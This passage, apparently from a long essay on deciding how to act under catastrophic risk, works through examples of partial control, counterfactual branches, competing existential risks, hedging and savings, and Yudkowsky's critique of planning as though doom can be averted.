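If the wizard could stop any dangerous outbreak from reaching the country, she would be left with only the 4 units from the buses. Control of the outbreak is therefore worth 4 − (−740) = 744 units. Finding out whether an outbreak was coming would be worth much less. If she knew one was coming, she would join the team, as she would have done anyway. If she knew there wouldn't be one, she would stay with the buses and gain 4 units. There is an 80% chance of no outbreak, so the information is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 units.

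The fact that control would be valuable does not show that anyone has it. Controlling a volcano would be worth a great deal to the people who live under it, but nobody can do it. The calculation is still useful for deciding where to look for influence. Suppose the civil servant has full control over whether her office keeps a box of masks, and the box is worth 1 unit. If she attended only to what she fully controlled, she would spend her time on the box, even though her tiny influence over the national plan is worth 10 units.

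She can also use the calculation to find options she may not have considered. If hiring ten more people for 100 units would guarantee a working plan, it would be well worth the cost, and arguing for the money might be a better use of her year than drafting.

The five tests give different answers in different circumstances. The first column of the table is the original case. In the second, four other divisions are certain to do enough to get the plan funded and ready. In the third, the virus spreads too fast for any plan to help.

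| | The plan may not be ready without her | Others will finish it anyway | No plan could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is preventing the catastrophe up to her alone? | No | No | No |
| Is it partly in her control, in Irvine's sense? | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Does joining change its probability? | Yes, by 0.1 points | No | No |
| Would she contribute to preventing it? | Possibly | Yes, if the plan prevents it | No |
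| What would it be worth to guarantee a plan? | 244 units | 0 | 0 |

Epictetus's test gives the same answer in every case, but her year would be well spent only in the first. To choose between the jobs, she needs to apply the difference test and estimate what is at stake.

### Duleba's two buckets

Writers addressing people frightened of catastrophes often use a simpler division. In *Another Way to Be Okay* (2023), Gretta Duleba writes for readers already convinced that something terrible is coming, whether from AI, climate change, a pandemic or political upheaval. She tells them to separate what they can control from what they can't, then act on the first and accept the second. Large catastrophes, she says, "mostly fall into the can't-control bucket."

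Her reason is that one person is unlikely to be able to fix such a problem. Even a leading AI researcher or an epidemiologist who develops vaccines "won't save everyone" alone. This is surely true, but it shows only that they lack full control. The epidemiologist could still save a million people. If the civil servant sorted her options by whether she could fix pandemics by herself, she would put preparedness in the second bucket and miss an act worth 10 units.

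Duleba's advice is less fatalistic than her sorting suggests. She thinks it is too soon to give up on everything, and says many of these problems would benefit from more people working on them directly. But she gives her readers permission to work on something else. She herself helps people with their relationships and sex lives, and hopes this makes the world a little more worth saving.

She also has a good reason for wanting people to let go of what they can't control. She says that those who can't accept their lack of control make themselves anxious, angry or depressed. She bases this on her experience of helping people with these fears, not on a controlled study, but it is easy to believe that someone who lies awake worrying about a pandemic harms herself and does nothing to stop it.

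People can mistake a hard problem for an impossible one. Duleba quotes a Mother Goose rhyme about ailments, which recommends trying to find the remedy if there is one and not minding if there is none. But an ailment whose remedy nobody has found yet looks just like one that has no remedy. For most of history, almost anyone would have said that nothing could be done about smallpox, but the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

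Sadler, in *Unpacking the "Dichotomy of Control"*, finds a similar warning in Epictetus. The *Discourses* describe what is and isn't up to us as a "preconception", a general idea that everyone has but that people tend to apply wrongly until they have worked to clarify it. Someone trying for the first time to separate what is up to them from what isn't should therefore expect to make mistakes.

Other people are especially easy to mistake for things you can't affect. A self-described "recovering Stoic" writing on Patheos recalls a fictional girl who endures a bully by thinking of him as a cloud passing over a lake. The writer once loved this image but came to see that a bully, unlike a cloud, might change. The civil servant could make the same mistake about a minister who has ignored every previous plan. She might be right to expect him to ignore hers, but she can still write to him and try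 to persuade him.

Underestimating her influence is also a harder mistake to correct. If she wrongly thinks she can influence the minister, she will try, and his silence will give her some evidence that she was wrong. If she wrongly thinks she can't, she won't try, so she may never find out. One reader who commented on Duleba's essay thinks people can accept almost anything without grieving, but still warned against becoming so accepting that one never acts.

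### How accurate are people's judgements of control?

*The Illusion of Control* (1975), by the psychologist Ellen Langer, reports some of the best-known evidence that people overestimate their control. In one study, office workers bought $1 lottery tickets, and some chose their own while others took the one the seller handed them. Before the draw, a researcher asked what price they would sell their ticket for. Those who had chosen asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96, although choosing a ticket does not improve its chances. In another study, students bet up to 25 cents a round on who would draw the higher card. They bet about 16 cents against an awkward, nervous opponent and about 11 cents against a confident one.

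Langer proposed that people become overconfident when a game of chance has features usually associated with skill, such as choice and competition. The lottery result may have other causes, since a person might want more money for a ticket she chose because she would hate to see someone else win with it. The card game is harder to explain that way. Preparing for a pandemic has many features of a skilled activity, including choices, practice and expert colleagues, and would have them even if the plan were useless. So the civil servant shouldn't treat the feeling of doing skilled work as evidence that the work is effective.

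Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson (1979) measured judgements of control more directly in *Judgment of Contingency in Depressed and Nondepressed Students*. They ran four experiments with 144 depressed and 144 nondepressed students, classified by a symptom questionnaire. In each of 40 rounds, a student chose whether to press a button that might control a green light. She then estimated how much control she had, from 0 to 100%. In some versions of the task she had none, because the light came on in 75% of rounds whether or not she pressed.

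Based on the theory of learned helplessness, psychologists had expected depressed students to underestimate their control, but their estimates were surprisingly accurate. The nondepressed students were fairly accurate in the first experiment, where they had control and no money was at stake. But when they had no control, they overestimated it if the light came on often or won them money. In the fourth experiment, where they had some control, they underestimated it if they were losing money. Psychologists named the depressed students' apparent advantage "depressive realism".

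The nondepressed students' mistakes suggest two ways the civil servant could go wrong. In most years, no outbreak overwhelms the hospitals, whatever the ministry does. Because this outcome is frequent and welcome, like the light that usually came on, an official who has worked on preparedness for ten quiet years may give her work too much credit. People living through a disaster, on the other hand, may underestimate how much their efforts are helping, as the students did when they were losing. But a pandemic is very different from a green light, and the students saw 40 results before they answered.

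*Sadder ≠ Wiser* (Dev, Moore, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) tested depressive realism again and found no evidence that people with more depressive symptoms were less prone to illusions of control. If depressed people did judge control more accurately, those who feel most hopeless about a catastrophe might be seeing the future clearly. The researchers registered their plans in advance, measured depressive symptoms, and gave 246 online workers and 134 students a version of the button-and-light task. Participants judged their control both during the task and at the end.

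The general claim that depressed people see their control more clearly is now hard to defend, although one failed replication does not rule out the effect in every case. The new result doesn't show that cheerful people are accurate either. The civil servant can learn very little about whether she could affect a pandemic from how hopeful or hopeless she feels, and she would do better to look for outside evidence.

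### Checking in practice

She does not need to measure her influence precisely. With the figures above, each percentage point she adds to the chance of a working plan is worth 5 units, and her year on the buses is worth 4, so she should join if she would add more than 0.8 points. She guessed 2 points, so she needs to find out whether the true figure is below 0.8.

Nobody can test a plan against a real pandemic in advance, but she can start with small trials of some of the links between her work and the result. The ministry could pick six of twelve hospitals at random, ask those six to follow a draft of the plan, and then run a surprise drill at all twelve. If masks reach those six in two days and the other six in five, the plan probably speeds up deliveries. She would still need to know whether faster deliveries keep hospitals from being overwhelmed, and whether the minister would pay for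 them.

She might test whether the minister is open to persuasion by sending his office a short proposal before committing a year to a long one. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the office is receptive, and that a receptive office would have a 60% chance of replying within a month, compared with 10% for an unreceptive one. A reply would raise the chance that the office is receptive to 60%, and a month without one would lower it to 10%. That drop is much too small to show that the minister can't be persuaded.

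Next, she should look at records of similar efforts, including how many of the ministry's earlier plans were funded and how many were used by hospitals. She should also look for plans that went ahead without an extra person like her, because a long list of successes doesn't by itself show how much she would add. A long list of failures can mislead her too, because it could rule out a large chance of success without ruling out a small one. If 50 earlier attempts to persuade ministers had all failed, it would be unlikely that each had as much as a 10% chance of success, since the chance of 50 failures in a row would then be about half of 1%. But if each had a 1% chance, 50 failures in a row would happen about 60% of the time.

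She can also ask people in a position to know. A virologist may have the best estimate of how likely an outbreak is but no idea whether the ministry acts on plans, while the official who buys the ministry's masks may know why the last plan stalled. It helps to ask how likely the plan is to be ready with her and how likely without her, and to ask before giving her own guess. The head of the team may exaggerate its importance, and someone who resigned in frustration may understate it, so she should talk to both.

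They may also tell her which skills the team lacks, which no general estimate of a recruit's influence would include. If the team has plenty of people who can draft a plan but nobody who knows how to move supplies and staff around the countryside, someone who has spent years running rural buses could add much more than 0.8 points.

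## How should you decide when your control is partial?

The civil servant could lower the chance of overwhelmed hospitals by a tenth of a percentage point. Many people have much less influence than that over the catastrophe they fear. They have to decide how to use it, and also how to live given the many possible futures in which it makes no difference.

### One million futures

A retired diplomat fears a nuclear war between two countries where she once served. She still has friends in both defence ministries and could invite them to private talks. She thinks there will probably be a war whether or not they meet. The talks might clear up a misunderstanding that would otherwise lead to war, but a newspaper might find out about them and embarrass one of the governments into taking a harder line.

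Suppose she imagines a million equally likely futures and sorts them by what would happen with and without the talks:

| Number of futures | If she holds the talks | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | war | war |
| 399,987 | peace | peace |
| 10 | peace | war |
| 3 | war | peace |

Each row is a branch, a set of possible futures grouped by how the outcome depends on her act. Branches are only a way of counting probabilities and don't imply that the other futures exist. The last two rows make up the pivotal branch, the 13 futures in which her act decides whether there is a war.

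The chance of war under each act is

P(war | do: hold talks) = (600,000 + 3) / 1,000,000 = 60.0003%

P(war | do: nothing) = (600,000 + 10) / 1,000,000 = 60.001%

So the talks lower the chance of war by 7 in a million, because they prevent war in 10 of the million futures and cause it in 3. Whether that is worth a sacrifice depends on the stakes and on how she should treat very small probabilities. But the 600,000 futures that end in war either way are no reason to stay at home, since they count equally against going and staying.

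Medical statisticians sort patients in the same way. Peña (2023), in *On the Probability of Immunity*, calls a patient doomed if she would die with or without a treatment, immune if she would survive either way, benefited if she would survive only with it, and harmed if she would survive only without it. *Mindel C. Sheps* (2022) cites a 1986 paper by Greenland and Robins for these response types. The treatment's average effect on survival is the probability of benefit minus the probability of harm, just as the diplomat's 7 is 10 minus 3.

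### Do the sizes of the branches matter?

Suppose the talks would prevent a war in 1,007 of the million futures and cause a war in 1,000 others. Her act would then be decisive in 2,007 futures instead of 13, but the chance of war would still fall by 7 in a million. If a war is worse than peace by V units, the expected benefit of the talks is 0.000007 × V in both cases.

Knowing the chance of war under each act therefore doesn't tell the diplomat how large the branches are. Doctors have the same difficulty, because they can't observe one patient both with and without a treatment. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) notes that an average effect can hide large differences between people, and that it is zero if equal numbers benefit and are harmed. In an example from Peña, 76% of patients recover with a drug and 31% without it. Together with records of patients who were not in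 the trial, these figures imply that the drug benefits between 45% and 61% of people. If no more than 25% would recover either way, the range narrows to between 51% and 61%. In the imaginary antibiotic trial in *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), the share of patients who benefit could be anywhere from a half to two thirds. If the diplomat knew only the two probabilities of war, the talks could prevent a war in anywhere from 7 to 399,997 futures.

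She has practical reasons to want a better estimate. If the branches contain 1,007 and 1,000 futures, and she has overestimated the 1,007 by 1%, the talks make war more likely. She also has more to gain from finding out how the talks could cause a war. If a more secure meeting place would prevent 500 of the 1,000 wars that the talks would cause, the chance of war would fall by 507 in a million instead of 7. In the original case, no precaution against causing a war could lower the chance by more than another 3 in a million.

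The sizes would also matter if she thought it worse to cause a war than to fail to prevent one. If she gave twice the weight to a war she caused, the original talks would still have a positive total, 10 − 2 × 3 = 4, but the riskier ones would have a very negative total, 1,007 − 2 × 1,000 = −993.

Statisticians disagree about whether this kind of weighting makes sense. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) discusses an objection based on Russian roulette, in which you must choose between a gun with a 1/6 chance of killing you and one with a 1/7 chance. If the two outcomes are independent, there is a 6/42 chance that only the first gun would kill you and a 5/42 chance that only the second would. Suppose someone gives being saved by choosing the second gun half as much weight as being saved by choosing the first. They would compare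 3/42 with 5/42 and absurdly choose the first gun, which is more dangerous.

Koch and colleagues reply that the same weights can be reasonable for a judge. Suppose demanding cash bail would prevent 14% of defendants from being arrested again but lead to the arrest of 12% who would otherwise not have been. The judge might still release the defendants without it, because she gives more weight to harm the state inflicts. Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences can satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice, provided they concern what would happen under every available act and not only what does happen.

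This proof shows that the weighting can be consistent, but not that anyone should adopt it. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the approach "dangerously misguided" and object to caring about outcomes that never happen. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) adds that when the outcome is death, a policy chosen this way will generally let more people die. That is a strong objection in the diplomat's case. A defendant may have a special complaint against a state that harmed him, but a nuclear war is just as bad for the people it kills whether the diplomat caused it or failed to prevent it.

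### Weighting futures by likelihood and impact

The diplomat's 7 in a million is an average over quite different situations. She doesn't know what the leaders of the two countries really want, and the talks would help more in some cases than in others. Suppose she makes these estimates:

| What the leaders want | Likelihood | Cut in the chance of war, if so | Likelihood × cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of them want war | 60% | 5 in a million | 3.0 |
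| They are undecided | 10% | 37 in a million | 3.7 |
| Most of them want peace | 30% | 1 in a million | 0.3 |
| Total | 100% | | 7.0 |

She can do the most good if leaders are undecided, but that case accounts for only about half of her expected effect, so she should plan for the others too. Suppose a formal agenda would raise her effect on undecided leaders from 37 to 41, but leaders who want war would refuse to send anyone to a formal meeting. Her total expected effect would fall to 4.4, so she should keep the talks informal. Planning only for the most likely case could be just as bad. If she took a tone that raised her effect in that case from 5 to 6 but lowered her effect on undecided leaders from 37 to 10, her total would be 4.9.

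She should estimate how likely each case is separately from how much she could do in it, and then multiply. If an election makes undecided leaders more likely, she can update the likelihoods without changing the other column. She should also consider cases that look almost hopeless. If she found a way to raise the 5 to 15, the total would rise from 7 to 13, because that case is so likely. If she instead assumed that the leaders are undecided and planned as though the war can be averted, she would be ignoring the 60%.

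*Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning*, an online essay from April 2026, gives a real example. Its writer's best guess is that a race to build AI will end in disaster and that one person can do little about it. The writer still took part in a weekend event about biological risks. These made up only a few percentage points of the future the writer expected, but they seemed possible to affect. The writer turned out to be less able to affect them than hoped. Estimates of impact can easily be wrong, and a weekend event is a quick way to check one.

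### How good are the worlds she would save?

The calculation so far treats every prevented war as equally valuable. Philip Trammell argues in *Which World Gets Saved* (2018) that this can be a mistake when the catastrophe would permanently end civilisation. Preventing a catastrophe makes a difference only in the worlds where it would otherwise have happened, and those worlds may be better or worse than average. Many people argue for preventing such catastrophes because the future could be very good, but the strength of that argument depends on how good the future would be in those particular worlds.

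Trammell's example is about human psychology. Violence may keep declining until people are permanently at peace, or people may be bound to keep having world wars and mass torture however good their circumstances. An asteroid is equally likely to hit either kind of world, but nuclear war is more likely in the violent kind, so preventing nuclear war disproportionately saves violent worlds.

Suppose the two kinds are equally likely, and that the long-run future is worth 100 in a peaceful world and −60 in a violent one. Deflecting an asteroid saves a future worth 20 on average. If nine in ten nuclear wars happen in violent worlds, preventing one saves a future worth

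0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (−60) = −44

On these figures, it would be better not to prevent the war. Trammell calls the risk of war a "fuse" in this extreme case, because a war would cut the future short before something worse happens. If the violent future is instead worth 20, preventing a war saves a future worth 28 and deflecting an asteroid saves one worth 60. Both are worth doing, but the asteroid should have priority if the two cost the same and are equally likely to work.

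One reader of *Which World Gets Saved* objected that many catastrophes are accidents, which tell us little about how violent people are. Trammell agreed that if much of the work on nuclear war prevents accidents, it may not differ much from deflecting asteroids. With the harsher figures above, preventing wars is worthwhile if more than about 69% of the wars prevented would be accidents that are equally likely in both kinds of world. Another reader doubted that human nature is so fixed. A leader who starts a war may be responding to an unusual situation, and even if most people today would do the same, their descendants might not.

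These objections make it very hard to put a number on the future of a world that nearly had a nuclear war. The −44 also leaves out the people alive now, who would die in the war. Many of them would be glad to go on living in a fairly violent world. Trammell's point is most useful for choosing between two ways of preventing a catastrophe. The diplomat's talks can work only if officials on both sides are willing to listen, so the worlds she saves may be more peaceful than most worlds on the brink of war. A system that shot down missiles would not depend on that willingness, so the worlds it saved would not be more peaceful for that reason.

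### Several catastrophes at once

A person who averts one catastrophe may lose everything to another. Suppose there is a 90% risk of a war that would kill everyone and a 10% risk of an equally deadly pandemic, and that the two are independent. Humanity survives only if it escapes both, so its chance of survival is the product of the chances of escaping each:

P(survival) = (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%

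Cutting the risk of war by 10 points, to 80%, raises the chance of survival from 9% to 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%. Cutting the risk of the pandemic by 10 points, to zero, raises it only to 0.1 × 1 = 10%. The second cut adds 1 point rather than 9 because people saved from the pandemic would still face a 90% risk of dying in a war, while people saved from war would face only a 10% risk of dying in the pandemic.

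This applies only if either catastrophe would destroy nearly everything. If the war and the pandemic would each kill a different million people, cutting either risk by 10 percentage points would be worth the same, however high the other risk was.

So a person who expects many other disasters has less reason to prevent any particular one. In work that Harris summarises for the Global Priorities Institute, the philosopher David Thorstad similarly finds that the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower. Suppose people get safely through this century. If every later century carries a 10% risk of extinction, they will survive nine more on average. If the risk is 50% a century, they will survive only one more on average, so there is much less future to save. However, someone who expects the danger to pass after this century can accept that the present risk is very high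 and still think there is a vast future to protect.

### How people divide money between risks

When you have to survive more than one catastrophe, choosing which risk to reduce is harder than it looks. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives an example with a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because it gives a 3.6% chance of surviving both (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% × 80%). Most people would probably choose the 40-point improvement.

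The paper also shows how to divide a budget between two risks, assuming that each dollar spent on a risk adds the same amount to the chance of surviving it. The method is to divide the present chance of surviving each risk by the amount the whole budget would add to it. In the example, this ratio is 4%/5% = 0.8 for the first risk and 40%/40% = 1 for the second. The money should go first to the risk with the lower ratio. Spending a fifth of the budget on the first risk raises its ratio to 1, and the rest should then be split equally, so the first risk gets 60% of the budget and the second gets 40%. The chance of surviving both is then 7% × 56% = 3.92%, which is higher than if the whole budget went to either one.

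Elga and colleagues tested whether people divide money in this way. They asked Americans recruited online to imagine directing an organisation that reduces existential risk, with $100 million to spend. Each participant solved 6 of 120 problems. In each problem, the participant learned how likely three independent disasters were and how much the money could reduce each risk, then divided the budget to minimise the chance that any of them would happen. The final sample for both experiments was 2,072 people who passed an attention check.

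In the first experiment, 783 participants sensibly gave more money to risks that money could reduce more. But they spread it too evenly and gave too little to the disasters humanity was least likely to survive. A simple rule based separately on the chance of survival and the effect of spending predicted their choices better than the optimal solution did.

The participants might have found the problems confusing, so the researchers presented them differently in the second experiment. They told 797 people how much the money would increase the chance of avoiding each disaster, and told another 492 how many times larger that chance would become if the whole budget were spent on preventing that disaster. This did not improve people's choices. The multiplying factors seem to have confused people too, since 59% of those who saw them failed the attention check, compared with about a third of the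 others.

Spreading money too evenly does more harm in some problems than in others. In the example with the 4% and 40% chances, an even split gives a 3.90% chance of survival, which is hardly worse than the best possible 3.92%. But suppose the whole budget could cut either the 90% risk of war or the 10% risk of a pandemic by 10 points. Spending it all on preventing war gives an 18% chance of survival, and an even split gives only 14.25%.

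Outside the laboratory, the first million dollars spent on a problem often does more good than the tenth, so it makes sense to spread money across problems. The participants may have applied this habit to problems where it did not fit. They were also members of the public, and Elga and colleagues say someone should repeat the study with policymakers. The researchers suggest showing people complete budgets, each labelled with its effect on the total risk. People can see that 18% is better than 14.25% even if they would not have thought to multiply.

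### The futures she cannot change

The diplomat's talks make no difference to 999,987 of the million futures, but her other choices still affect what happens in them. In the 600,000 that end in war whatever she does, she can make the time before the war better and perhaps help some people survive it. In the 399,987 that stay peaceful, she may live for decades and will need a pension and somewhere to live.

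*Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning* compares preparing for those peaceful futures to hedging, which means making a bet that pays off when other things go badly. A wheat farmer expects to sell 100 bushels at between $4 and $8 each and has costs of $550. He would lose $150 at the lowest price, so he bets that the price will be low. The bet doesn't change the price of wheat, but if the price is low, his winnings make up for some of the loss. Someone who expects a catastrophe can hedge by preparing for the case where it never comes. The writer concludes that "even doomers should plant some trees" and has planted two avocado trees, which take about a decade to bear fruit.

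After working on the first atomic bombs, the physicist Richard Feynman thought it was useless to make new things. In *Los Alamos From Below*, he recalls sitting in a New York restaurant after the war and thinking about how many of the buildings around him a bomb like Hiroshima's would destroy. When he saw people building a bridge or a road, he thought they were crazy. By the time he told this story in a 1975 lecture, the bridges had been useful for 30 years, and he was glad that other people had gone ahead.

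New York could have survived a high risk by luck, so its survival doesn't show that Feynman overestimated the danger. But even if he was right about the danger, he could have been wrong that building bridges was useless. Suppose a bridge costs as much as five years of its benefits, would otherwise last indefinitely, and has a 10% chance of being destroyed each year. It has only about a 4% chance of lasting 30 years, but it will give nine years of benefits on average, so people should build it. If the yearly chance of destruction were 20%, it would give only four years on average, and they shouldn't. To show that the bridge was useless, Feynman would have needed to think that the bombs were coming very soon, not just that they were almost certain to come eventually.

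### Which savings to hold and how much to save

The chance of catastrophe affects how much you should save, but not which savings you should hold. *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning* describes how its writer and their spouse sold their OpenAI shares in 2025. They sold partly because of their beliefs about the company, but mostly because they thought that if they were still alive to enjoy the money in 2040, the shares would probably have become worthless.

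Suppose someone wants to invest 100 units until 2040. Shares in an AI company will be worth 400 if AI kills everyone that year and 20 if it doesn't, while an ordinary fund will be worth 150 either way. If she has a 40% chance of surviving, the shares have the higher expected price:

Shares: 0.6 × 400 + 0.4 × 20 = 248

Fund: 0.6 × 150 + 0.4 × 150 = 150

But she can't spend money after everyone has died. If she counts only the money she could use, the shares are worth 0.4 × 20 = 8 and the fund 0.4 × 150 = 60. The fund would still be worth more if her chance of survival were 70% or 5%, because that chance multiplies both payoffs. So she should compare investments by what they would pay if she survived. Someone who fears AI still has a reason to keep such shares if they think AI companies would be extremely valuable in the futures where people survive.

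How much to save is a different decision, because money spent today is useful whether or not there is a catastrophe. Suppose the diplomat can spend some money now for a benefit of 100 units, or invest it for a benefit of 150 units later if she is still alive. With about a 40% chance of surviving, saving is worth 0.4 × 150 = 60 units, so she should spend the money. With a 70% chance, saving is worth 105 units, so she should save. Spending and saving are equally good when the chance is two thirds. Her talks hardly affect this decision, since changing the chance of survival by 7 in a million changes the value of saving by about a thousandth of a unit.

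When she would need the money also matters. If her 40% is the chance of getting through the next 30 years, and the danger is the same every year, she has about an 86% chance of getting through the next five. An investment that pays 150 in five years is then worth about 129, and she should make it. The 30-year figure is too low to use for near-term expenses such as next winter's heating bill.

The sum above is for one decision, and it doesn't mean she should spend everything. Her tenth holiday this year would be worth much less to her than the first. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who thinks advanced AI would very likely destroy everything of value unless people solve some extremely difficult problems, makes a similar point in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*. He says spending more now can be worthwhile, but the benefits quickly diminish. He advises people to go on saving nearly as much as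 they would have otherwise, because a normal future may still arrive and being unprepared for it is stressful in the meantime.

Mowshowitz also warns against borrowing heavily because you expect the world to end before the debt is due. If you borrow money until 2033 and prepare to repay it, you gain little, but if you don't prepare, being even slightly wrong about the date will put you in serious trouble. He repeats a story, without giving a source, that staff at the RAND Corporation, who planned American nuclear strategy, didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. Even if they had good reason to doubt that they would reach retirement, that alone didn't justify saving nothing, because retiring without savings would have been very hard.

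### Present and future value

People can use or invest more than money. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Ruby calls enjoying value now "harvesting" and preparing for value later "sowing". The diplomat harvests when she has dinner with her sister and sows when she writes to the ministries or plants a tree. In theory, a likely catastrophe shifts the balance towards harvesting, because she is less likely to live to see the results of what she sows.

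But Ruby thinks the balance depends mostly on what a person needs to flourish, which varies from person to person. People who put off all enjoyment tend to work badly and may lose sight of what they are working for. So the diplomat shouldn't count dinner with her sister only as time taken from preventing a war, because it may help her write better letters the next day.

Some activities are worthwhile in nearly every branch. Duleba, in *For every ailment under the sun*, advises people to keep improving their own lives and the lives of those around them, because they will be glad they did whether or not the catastrophe comes. She warns against doing all the work first and expecting the reward decades later. If the diplomat teaches her grandson to play the piano, they will both enjoy it next week, and he may still be playing in fifty years. A course he hates that will benefit him only when he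 is forty is a much worse bet if he may not live that long.

Ruby also passes on an idea from a colleague, Habryka, about trading with yourself in other possible worlds. You work harder in the worlds where your effort matters more, and in exchange you spend more time on your hobbies in the worlds where it matters less. Suppose the diplomat thinks the ministries are equally likely to be open or closed to her ideas. An hour of her work lowers the chance of war by 4 units if they are open and by 1 if they are closed. If she works 10 hours a week in either case, she lowers the chance of war by an average of 25 units a week. If she works 20 hours when they are open and none when they are closed, she works the same number of hours on average but lowers it by 40.

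Only one of the worlds is actual, so this is not really a trade. If the ministries are open, she will be tired, and no other version of her will compensate her. The rule is still good as long as the extra hours are not much harder on her than the first ten and she can tell which situation she is in. She might begin by sending a few letters to both ministries and give up her evenings only if somebody answers.

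## Should you plan as though the catastrophe can be averted?

The diplomat thought most of the leaders probably wanted war, so she would have planned badly if she had assumed they were undecided. People sometimes defend this kind of assumption by arguing that if their plan can't work, everyone is doomed anyway, so they lose nothing by assuming it can.

Suppose astronomers expect a large comet to hit the Earth in eight years and kill everyone. An engineer wants to build a laser that would heat one side of the comet and push it off course. Her colleagues think the beam will almost certainly be too weak. She answers them with this argument:

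1. If the laser can't work, everyone will die whatever she does.
2. If everyone will die whatever she does, she loses nothing by assuming that the laser will work.
3. If the laser can work, she may save everyone by assuming that it will.
4. So she should assume that it will work.

### When is there nothing to lose?

This is dominance reasoning, with "the laser can work" and "the laser can't work" as the states. Her decision doesn't affect which of these is true, so she avoids the fatalist's mistake about the air raid. But her first two premises are true only if the laser costs nothing, does no harm and diverts nothing from a better plan.

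Suppose the laser has a 1% chance of working, and the same money would pay for a rocket with a 3% chance of knocking the comet aside. The first premise is then false, because the rocket would have succeeded in some of the futures where the laser fails. If she gets the money, everyone's chance of survival is 1% instead of 3%.

The laser could also do harm. Astronomers can be wrong about a comet's path, so suppose there is a 10% chance that this one will miss the Earth. If the laser would turn a fifth of those misses into hits, it lowers the chance of survival by 2 percentage points. In the 90% of cases where the comet would have hit, the laser has a 1% chance of working, which raises the chance of survival by only 0.9 points.

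Even a harmless laser with no rival has a cost. Suppose survival is worth 10,000 units, and paying for the laser would take 20 units of comfort from people in what will probably be their last eight years. If the laser has a 1% chance of success, it is worth 100 units and they should build it. If the chance is 0.1%, it is worth only 10 units, less than the comfort they would give up, so they should not build it.

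If the laser were free and safe and nobody had a better idea, the engineer should build it. But she wouldn't need to assume that it will work, because a 1% chance of saving everyone is better than none. The assumption changes her decision only if the true odds don't justify the plan, and in that case it leads her to the wrong decision.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), criticises this argument in "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", posted on 1 April 2022. Near the end, an imaginary reader asks whether the essay is all an April Fool's joke, and Yudkowsky answers, "Why, of course!" A colleague later explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that only the title and this answer were jokes. Yudkowsky thought humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI was very low, though not literally the 0%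 that parts of the essay suggest. Some researchers at the institute were less pessimistic. When the colleague had surveyed them a year earlier, the five who replied put the risk at between 66% and 98%.

Yudkowsky thinks that the futures in which people survive look quite unlike the one the engineer assumes. In those futures, people kept an accurate view of how bad things were and improved their chances where they could. Then something turned out to be easier than they expected, and they had the resources and good sense to use it. For instance, the comet might be a loose heap of rubble that a small explosion would scatter, or another country might reveal a powerful secret rocket. If there are 20 such possibilities, each with an independent 0.5% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is true is nearly 10%. Good telescopes and trained crews would help with most of them, while the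 laser relies on one of them.

This is a good reason to prepare for more than one kind of luck, but a telescope can't move a comet, so someone eventually has to choose a particular way of moving it. Yudkowsky also warns that most surprises make a difficult project harder. When engineers misunderstand something basic about a rocket, it usually blows up sooner than they feared rather than reaching its target on half the fuel.

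He also says that people who reason in this way rarely stop at one assumption. Whenever they meet another unwelcome fact, they say that they are doomed if it is true, so they may as well assume it is false. Suppose the engineer assumes that she can make the beam strong enough, that the government will pay for it, that the comet's surface will heat as she expects, that the mirrors will stay aligned and that other countries won't stop her. If each assumption has a 20% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is

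0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032, or 0.032%

That is about 1 in 3,000. The fifth assumption may have felt no more reckless than the first, but by then she was planning for a world that almost certainly doesn't exist. A plan with a 1% chance of success would be 31 times as likely to work. Yudkowsky says that if there were a good argument for staking everything on an improbable assumption, you could use it only once, and that people who use it don't usually count how many times they've done so.

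His next objection is that plans in unfamiliar fields are less likely to work than they seem. He says that a plan which seems to have a 40% chance of working in a complicated and untested field really has a 0% chance, and that even one which seems to him certain to work might have 50%. He gives no evidence for these figures, and they can't be right for every field. But there is a good reason to expect people to overestimate their plans. Someone who thinks of ten schemes will pursue the one that looks best, and it may look best because she has missed its faults.

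Finally, Yudkowsky thinks that desperate schemes often do harm. Their inventors tend to answer criticism by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise, so they never fix the faults. The schemes also use up money and talent that more careful projects need. He is equally opposed to lying to the public about how much hope there is. If good people lied, nobody could rely on what they said, and they would struggle to get others to cooperate when a real opportunity came.

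These objections show that the engineer should treat the plan as having a 1% chance of success when comparing it with the alternatives. People may still be right to try such a plan, since it could be the best one they have.

### Counting progress in log odds

An honest estimate of the odds can hurt morale. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short restatement of Yudkowsky's idea, says that people who care a lot about survival but see no decent chance of it often do nothing, when they should do whatever gives the best chance. Ideally, they would change this tendency, but experience suggests that this is really hard.

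Yudkowsky's remedy is to aim for something you can achieve, which he calls helping humanity to die with more dignity. He doesn't mean accepting death quietly. He measures dignity by humanity's log odds of survival, so the only way to earn it is to make survival more likely. If p is the chance of survival,

log odds = log₂(p / (1 − p))

The unit is the bit, and adding one bit doubles the odds. How much that adds to the chance of survival depends on where you start:

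| Chance before | Odds before | Odds after one more bit | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 2 to 999 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 2 to 9 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 18 to 1 | 94.7% | 4.7 |

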